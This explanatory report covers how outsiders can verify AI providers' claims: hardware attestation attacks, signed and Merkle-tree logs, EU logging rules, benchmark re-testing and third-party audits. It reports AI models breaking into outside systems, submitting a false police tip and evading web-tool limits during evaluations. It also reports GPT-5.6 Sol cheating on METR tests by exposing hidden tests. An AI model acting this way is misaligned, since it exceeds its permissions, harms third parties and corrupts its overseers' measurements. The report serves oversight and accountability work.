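Trusted hardware protects a virtual machine well against other software on the server, but less well against a person who can open the case. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* attack, published in October 2025, uses a device on the connection between the processor and its memory to observe encrypted traffic. It extracted secret keys from protected environments on current Intel and AMD processors. NVIDIA's GPU attestation depends on those environments, so the attack broke that too. SecurityWeek put the cost of the device at under $1,000. Two similar attacks from the same period, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

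AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside what its technology is meant to stop, and that it plans no fix. Intel likewise said its position on such attacks had not changed, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these would probably be expensive.

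The vendors' position is easier to accept when the attacker is a remote hacker. But a customer worried about model substitution suspects the provider, which may have the servers in its own building. A provider that extracted the right keys might produce valid reports for software it wasn't running. That would take skilled staff and deliberate fraud, so attestation is still good evidence against mistakes and casual cost cutting.

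Such fraud is harder when one company controls the software and another controls the machines, because the two would have to collude or one would have to break into the other's equipment. Apple, for example, runs its software on Google's servers. A list of approved machines also helps, because an attacker then can't use keys from a chip bought elsewhere. Trail of Bits found that Meta's system accepted attestations from machines that weren't Meta's, and Meta now logs the identities of its authorised servers. Apple keeps a similar ledger of the Google hardware it uses. Neither list would stop an operator from attacking a machine that is already on it.

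## Logs and version records

When someone disputes an AI answer months later, a proof or attestation helps only if the customer kept it with the request and the answer. Ordinary logs record software events and help engineers find faults, but whoever runs the system can usually edit them. A log meant to serve as evidence for outsiders needs fuller entries and some protection against later changes.

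### What a record must hold

Suppose an applicant challenges a summary that the agency's model wrote in March. The table lists what the record should contain and how much of it a customer typically has.

| Item | Use in a dispute | What the customer typically has |
|---|---|---|
| Full request and response | Fixes the question and the answer | Its own copy, which a gateway may have altered on the way |
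| Time | Shows which version and settings were live | A time from its own clock or the provider's |
| Exact model version, ideally a hash of the weights | Links the answer to a tested checkpoint | A model name |
| System prompt | Rules out hidden instructions | Its own prompt, without any text that others added |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Allow someone to recompute the answer | The settings it asked for |
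| Tool calls and their results | Show where outside facts came from | The calls that its own software ran, and some of the provider's |
| Filters, with their versions and results | Show whether a safeguard blocked or redirected the request | Sometimes a refusal notice |
| Signature | Stops the signer from denying the record | None |

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The most useful signature comes from whoever ran the model. If the agency signs its own log, the signature shows that the log hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the provider ever sent those words. A reseller's signature covers only what the reseller passed on.

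### Model names, fingerprints and retirement

A model alias such as "gpt-4o" points to whichever version the developer currently prefers, while a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is meant to keep pointing to the same version. Requesting the dated name is called version pinning. An agency that approved a model based on a safety report should pin the version, because the developer can switch an alias to a different model without any change in the agency's software.

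Anthropic has promised in its documentation that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. That promise covers only the model, not the whole service. Customers who had pinned Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would presumably have seen the same model name in every response, even from the misconfigured servers.

In November 2023, OpenAI began returning a "system fingerprint" along with the model name in responses from its Chat Completions interface. The fingerprint is a short code that changes when the company changes its server configuration. A customer who saved the codes could tell that something had changed between two answers, but not what, because OpenAI published no key to them. Its newer Responses interface launched in March 2025 without the fingerprint, though it returns the temperature, the customer's instructions and the list of tools with each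 answer.

Pinning works only until the developer retires the model. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Microsoft's Azure has let customers choose whether a deployment upgrades as soon as there is a new version, upgrades when the old version expires, or stops working when the old version expires. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so someone could in principle replay an old answer, but only with Anthropic's help. An agency should collect any baseline answers or proofs it wants before the retirement date.

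Customers would learn more from a published list of changes than from a model's name. Each entry would give a date, a hash of the weights, and the versions of the system prompt, filters and serving software. When Claude Code got worse in the spring of 2026, users with such a list could have matched their complaints to the day Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, or the day it added a line to the system prompt. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning would have been harder to spot, because it would have appeared only as another software release.

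### Receipts and hash chains

A provider could send a signed receipt with each answer, containing the time and a hash of the full record. If it later produced a different version of the record, the hash wouldn't match, and the provider could hardly deny signing the receipt. This protects a customer who keeps the receipts, but an auditor checking whether the whole log is intact needs something that links the entries.

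The simplest way is a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the hash of entry i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two values end to end, and hᵢ is the chain's value after i entries. Each value depends on every entry up to that point, so if someone alters entry 500, h₅₀₀ and every later value change.

A hash chain protects the log only if someone outside the provider has a copy of a recent hash. Otherwise the provider can change an old entry, recompute the hashes from that entry onward in seconds, and present a chain that looks valid.

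Chains are also inefficient for checking a single entry. To show that the first of 1,048,576 entries belongs to a chain, the provider must supply the hashes of the 1,048,575 entries after it, about 34 MB at 32 bytes each.

### Finding one entry among a million

A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, greatly reduces the data needed for this check. The log operator hashes every entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one value, the root, is left.

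In a log of four entries, A, B, C and D, the operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes of A and B into one value and those of C and D into another, and then combines these two values into the root. To show the agency that C is in the log, the operator sends the hash of D and the combined value for A and B. The agency hashes its own copy of C, combines that hash with the hash of D, and combines the result with the value for A and B. It then compares the outcome with the published root, which would not match if C were forged.

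A proof for a log of four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. For about a billion entries, the proof is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

The tree also lets outsiders easily check that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log doubles from 1,048,576 entries to 2,097,152. The old root is now the root of the new tree's left half, so the operator sends one hash, the root of the right half. An outsider combines it with the old root and should get the new root. Other sizes can take more hashes, but a few dozen are enough for any realistic log.

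Outsiders see only hashes, so the operator can publish the roots without revealing anyone's questions. But if a record is short or predictable, someone could guess its text and check the guess by hashing it. Adding a random number to each record before hashing prevents this. It also lets the provider delete a record and its random number while leaving the tree intact, which would help in privacy disputes over retained chats.

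### Different histories for different people

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, showing the agency one that contains the disputed summary and an auditor one that omits it. Each tree is internally consistent, so all the proofs pass. The agency and the auditor would discover this if they compared roots, but customers of the same company rarely have reason to do so.

Witnesses compare the log's roots on behalf of customers. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it signed. When the log grows, the witness asks for proof that the new tree extends the old one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Customers reject any root that doesn't have enough witness signatures.

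If there are five witnesses and customers require three signatures on each root, two conflicting roots need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. In general, if customers require k signatures from n witnesses, an operator needs at least 2k − n witnesses to sign both roots. Requiring four of the five signatures raises that number from one to three, but the log then stalls whenever two witnesses are offline. Witnesses handle only hashes, so a rival company could serve as one without seeing any customer's data.

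### The precedent of web certificates

Browsers rely on certificates, signed statements that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, made false certificates for Google and other sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google responded with Certificate Transparency, which they specified in 2013. An issuer submits each certificate to public Merkle-tree logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it within a set time, typically 24 hours. Chrome has required these promises for all new public certificates since April 2018.

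Certificate Transparency has caught wrongly issued certificates. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued without Google's request. The system has been weaker against log operators who show different trees to different users. Its designers expected browsers and websites to catch this by passing tree roots to one another, but that never became common practice, and the designers of newer logs have turned to witnesses instead.

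Google could recognise the false certificate because it knew which ones it had ordered. No one outside the provider has equivalent knowledge when reading an AI log. If an entry lists GPT-6 Astra as the model that wrote a summary, the agency cannot tell from the entry whether that is true. Certificate Transparency is therefore a good model for keeping AI records intact, but it offers little help in finding out whether they are correct.

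Most AI logs in use record releases, not individual answers. Apple logs its server software, and Meta also logs hashes of weights and system prompts. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing model files. The tool can enter each signature in a public log, so that anyone hosting an open model can check that their copy is the one the developer released. SCITT, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, has been designing a more general system in which a company signs a statement about a product and a log registers it and returns a receipt. The system in *Attestable Audits* is only a prototype, but it comes closest to recording individual answers, because its protected machine signs each one together with the prompt and the model's hash.

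Researchers have given the subject little attention. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, five dealt with accountability and provenance, and much of that work is on watermarks. A watermark stays in the text, but it can't replace a log because it doesn't preserve the request, the time or the settings. Zhou and colleagues also cite work showing that anyone who can query a watermarked service can learn enough to forge some kinds of watermark on other text, or to remove them.

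### False entries and missing ones

A secure log preserves false entries as well as true ones. If a provider answers a request with Opus 4.8 but records the model as "Fable 5" and signs the entry, the log will keep that false entry unchanged. The signature is still useful because the provider can't later change its claim if other evidence contradicts it. To make the entry credible, the provider would have to attach a hardware attestation or a proof tied to its commitment to the weights, or store enough data for a trusted party to recompute the answer.

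Omission is harder to deal with because the proofs cover only what is in the log, so they all still pass if the provider never enters a request. A customer with a receipt can show the signed promise and demand the matching entry, and one who gets no receipt knows immediately that something is wrong. But AI agents also affect people who aren't customers, and those people have no receipt and may not know that an AI was involved.

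### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits or serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. Under the Act, the company that puts such a system on the market is its "provider", and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer". The company that runs the underlying language model may be neither, in which case Article 25 requires it and the provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

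Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and oversee its operation. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention the model version, the system prompt or a signature. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control.

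None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that delayed them appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems in the high-risk categories of Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain all three logging articles.

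The delay is meant partly to give the EU's standards committee time to finish its work. Its standards could require tamper-evident logs, but Article 12 itself doesn't rule out logs that the provider can edit. The duties also might not apply to the agency's summaries at all, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, provided they don't profile people.

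A related duty takes effect earlier, on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. From then, generative systems that were on the market before 2 August must mark their output in a machine-readable way. The mark must show that a machine made the text, but it doesn't have to identify the model.

### What Anthropic's records revealed, and when

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, the model submitted a tip in which it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields empty (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

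Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then searched the site's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

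The police site had held a record of the event since July, but the tip was anonymous and nothing in it showed that an AI had written it. Only Anthropic could link the tip to one of its models, and only if somebody searched its transcripts, the stored logs of what its models had done.

OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted Anthropic to search its evaluation transcripts. The review started on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to a follow-up letter from members of Congress on Rep. Casar's website. The concern then was more serious because Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. By the company's account at the time, the earliest case dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

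*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence had been stored for about seven months. A company that kept logs for only six months, the EU's minimum for high-risk systems, could have deleted it by then.

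Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search was much better than the first, but it also relied on one of Anthropic's own models to judge what its models had done.

Anthropic made the false tip public on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal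 and notified each agency. According to Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026), the company found these cases in the review that began in July, and has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents.

The delay in discovering the break-ins came from not looking or from looking in the wrong place, so hash chains and witnesses would not have shortened it. They could have shown that nobody had edited the transcripts since January, which would matter to an investigator who doubted the company. A separate log of network connections might have helped more. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made that false in all four break-ins. A firewall's record of outgoing traffic would have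 revealed the error without anyone having to guess which transcripts to read.

Outsiders can check the Philadelphia case better than the rest because the police had their own copy of the tip. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but without the names the public can't compare the company's account with the records of the sites concerned.

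Signed web requests would let a site identify an AI visitor without waiting for its developer to disclose the visit. In 2025 OpenAI began signing the requests that its ChatGPT agent sends to websites, so that a site can confirm where they came from. If Claude's test traffic had carried such a signature and the police site had stored it, the department could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July. The network equipment that carries the traffic would have to add the signature, because operators who wrongly believe a test is offline are unlikely to set it up to sign requests.

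## Checking capability claims by independent re-testing

Vendors use test scores to show how well a model works. Buyers can't learn this from a record of which model answered a request, even a perfect one. To check a score by rerunning the test, an outsider needs access to the same model and a full description of the original run.

### What a score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading the answers. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming skill, has 500 tasks built from bugs that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. It edits the code and passes the task if the edited code passes tests that the model hasn't seen.

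Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the independent nonprofit runs the benchmark. A program called a scaffold carries out the model's commands on a test computer and returns the output, one step at a time. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human programmer's repair. In February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold, test computers and token limits, and scores rose significantly although the models had not changed.

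To repeat a vendor's score, a tester needs to know at least the following:

| What the vendor should disclose | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and active safeguards | Refused or redirected questions may count as failures, as with Claude Fable 5 |
| Prompt | A model that isn't told to leave the tests alone may rename something they rely on, and fail |
| Tools and scaffold | A model that can't run its own code can't check its repair |
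| Time and token limits | At the limit, the model must submit whatever it has |
| Tasks used | OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic 489 for Sonnet 3.7 |
| Attempts per task | A model that solves a task half of the time solves it at least once in four tries 94% of the time |
| Grading | Tests may reject correct work or accept a trick |
| Number of runs, including unpublished ones | The vendor may have reported its luckiest run |

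Some of these matter less than they seem to. For example, Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. That could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and would change GPT-5 Mini's by 0.1.

### How far apart chance can put two runs

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 500 questions. Its score will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of

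√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The gap between two such scores varies more, because both of them move. Its standard deviation is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points, and 95% of gaps are smaller than 1.96 times that, about 5 points. One run at 78% and another at 82% would be nothing unusual.

This calculation applies to two runs that use different questions from the same pool. Runs on the same questions usually differ less, because a model always solves some questions and never solves others. If it always solves 350 of the 500, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time, its average score is still 80%. But 95% of the gaps between two runs are then below about 2.8 points.

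For comparison, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That gain of 6 percentage points was only slightly larger than the gap that chance could produce on fresh questions.

### The Llama 4 ranking

When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the company's head of generative AI announced in a post, which Willison reproduced, that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena) is a public ranking in which visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and how strong its opponents are.

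The version that scored 1417 was not the one Meta had released. LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to please human voters (Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which The Decoder (2025) said showed the variant giving long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April (The Decoder, 2025). A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" (The Verge Today, *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*).

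Meta had described the tested model as "experimental", which gave careful readers some warning. The released model wasn't poor, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the organisation was tracking at the time. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its score of 1417 got a different model from the one that had been tested.

LMArena could correct the ranking quickly because the released weights were open, but it could not do this for closed models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found no guarantee that the publicly ranked version matched the one customers could buy. They also found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before the Llama 4 release.

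Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody tampers with a model. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest of their scores would on average be about two standard deviations too high, or 3.6 points on the 500-question test above. Private testing also gives a company more of the site's data to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, as the paper discloses.

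In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was on bad terms with the company by then, but his account fits what LMArena had found.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A tester can repeat a run exactly, get the same score and still learn little about the model's skill. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keep 500 good ones. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

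OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests looked for a function called get_annotation, which the task description doesn't name, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that weren't in the description.

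That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't review were perfect. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. A model that fixed every bug correctly, but couldn't guess what the tests required, might score only about 84%.

Models could pass these tests if they had seen the answers in training. The projects are public, and AI developers train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its written reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the task's description and fix, including the line numbers.

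This is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how much that exposure raised any model's score. The questioner also had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that the questioner hadn't leaked them, and people reviewed the strongest examples.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Epoch AI's precautions against cheating during the test can't remove what a model learned beforehand.

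### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a person would need. An 11-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a person 11 hours, not to how long the model works.

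OpenAI gave METR more than a customer gets. METR says it had access to the model's final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably without some of the safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide for OpenAI's programming agent, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

The model often cheated. In one task it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but removed all the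 data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. At 11.3 hours, the model would be roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A vendor could have published the highest figure without stating the grading rule, and readers could not have known that another rule produced a figure less than a twentieth as large.

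METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent judgement depended partly on the vendor's own numbers.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR reports an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR deserves credit for disclosing these terms, and its findings were unflattering to OpenAI, but readers can't tell from one published report how OpenAI would have handled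 less welcome findings.

### Products sold for one purpose

Buyers of specialised products often have only one accuracy figure to go on. Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, challenged this figure in 2025.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind the product. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their test on academic text, but Workado's customers mainly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. In the students' published results for non-academic text, the best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2%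 of AI-written texts.

The FTC's announcement then confused the two figures, giving 53% as the accuracy and comparing the product to a coin toss. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, since the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%, whereas a coin toss would be right about half of them. The vendor's claim was still badly wrong for the kind of text customers checked, and anyone could have found that out by looking up the model, without running a test.

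According to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC made the order final after a public comment period. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), it must also describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and the order lasts 20 years. The advertisements had been gone for more than a year by the time of the formal complaint in August 2025.

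A performance figure can mislead buyers even when the vendor has calculated it correctly. Epic Systems sells US hospitals record-keeping software and a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported that the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. The 2021 study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays.

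Epic and the researchers had evaluated the model differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after the clinician acted, since an alert is of little use once treatment has begun. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes the researcher Karandeep Singh as saying only 12% of alerts concerned a patient who went on to have sepsis. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

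Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. However, the study followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. They made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

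More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the critical study. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for that version.

Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarises hospital patients' records, claimed a "severe hallucination rate" (serious invented content) of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

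A tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 had one. Even then, the figure would mean little if "severe" were undefined or if the company had counted sentences instead of summaries. Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that the settlement requires Pieces, for five years, to publish its definition and method or hire an independent auditor. That was a sensible remedy, but it didn't give hospitals an independently measured rate.

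### Independent testers and their money

An independent tester can evaluate every vendor's model with the same set-up, which makes comparisons fairer than those based on launch announcements. It can also publish results that a vendor would leave out.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own copy of the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on rented processors, using the developer's recommended settings. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to rule out errors in its set-up. Without such a check, a result that differs from the vendor's may be due to the tester's error.

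Government testers also run short of good tasks. CAISI estimated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and reported a wider margin of error as a result. If a model solves half of 41 tasks, the margin of error on its score is about 15 percentage points either way. CAISI doesn't depend on AI companies for income, but its reports compare Chinese models with American ones, and its own government has an interest in the result.

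Epoch AI gets most of its funding from donations. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, as well as paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The page also says that Epoch AI holds some AI and semiconductor shares and seeks full editorial independence in its partnerships. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from Epoch AI. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the first public announcement did not explain OpenAI's ownership of the problems or its access to them. Readers therefore couldn't take either into account when OpenAI reported its own model's score.

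Artificial Analysis tests more than 1,000 endpoints and sells subscriptions and custom benchmarking. It states that providers cannot pay for results, changes to its methods or a listing. Its founders have described running tests from accounts that don't carry the company's name, in case a provider serves known testers a better model.

LMArena, now called Arena, is in a more awkward position because it sells rankings and analytics to the companies it ranks. Asplund, in *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, estimates that Arena's sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year by June 2026. This income gives the site a reason to keep large vendors happy, though it doesn't prove bias.

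### From a benchmark to the buyer's own work

The sepsis model's results vary widely from one buyer to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version in which AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where patients were sicker and sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illnesses in very sick patients.

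Even an accurate AUC may not show a buyer how useful a system's alerts will be. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the second version had an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at a university hospital in Oregon. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each, 20% of alerts were right in Cleveland and 26% in Oregon. Cleveland's alerts were less reliable despite its higher AUC because sepsis was much rarer there (1.8% of visits against 6.4%). The required alarm threshold also varied between sites, from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many cases or flooded its staff with alerts.

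The agency that summarises licence applications would face the same problem. A high score for repairing Python code, or a high rank among people who like emoticons, is little evidence of whether a summary will omit the fact that decides an application. The agency could take 500 past applications, have staff grade the model's summaries without knowing which version wrote them, and repeat the test through its real endpoint, with its own prompts and filters, after every change of model. Keeping the applications private would also keep them out of public training data. With 500 cases, though, a drop of two or three points could still be due to chance.

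## How an outside audit of safety claims works

An agency can test a model on its own past cases, but it can't see from its customer account how the developer's staff use a model before release, what went wrong in training, or whether a safeguard runs on every server. Checking claims about these things requires a third-party audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside audits of safety claims. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must use deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

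### Testing a model, reviewing an argument, auditing a practice

People use "audit" for kinds of work that support quite different conclusions. In a model test, the evaluator gives the model tasks and measures its responses, for example how often it helps with a cyberattack. The quality of the tasks limits what the result can show. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

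The developer writes a safety case, a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough. A reviewer then checks it for weak steps and missing evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

An audit of practices compares what a company does with a standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's own policy. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers tools for these audits: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for those people, a rubric for grading the process and its results, and a template for the report.

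Any of these can be accurate and still give a false picture of the company. An auditor might examine the public product while staff use a riskier version internally, or test a set-up that the company changes a week later. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A company with a well-guarded public service may still protect its model weights poorly, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole, even when an audit covers only one part of it.

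Rules that require audits can fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The paper warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### Auditing one claim

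Suppose a developer states, "We monitor all internal use of this model." No test of the model can settle this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the coverage of a company's monitors as an example of a control that can matter as much as the model itself. (Apollo tests AI models for deception.)

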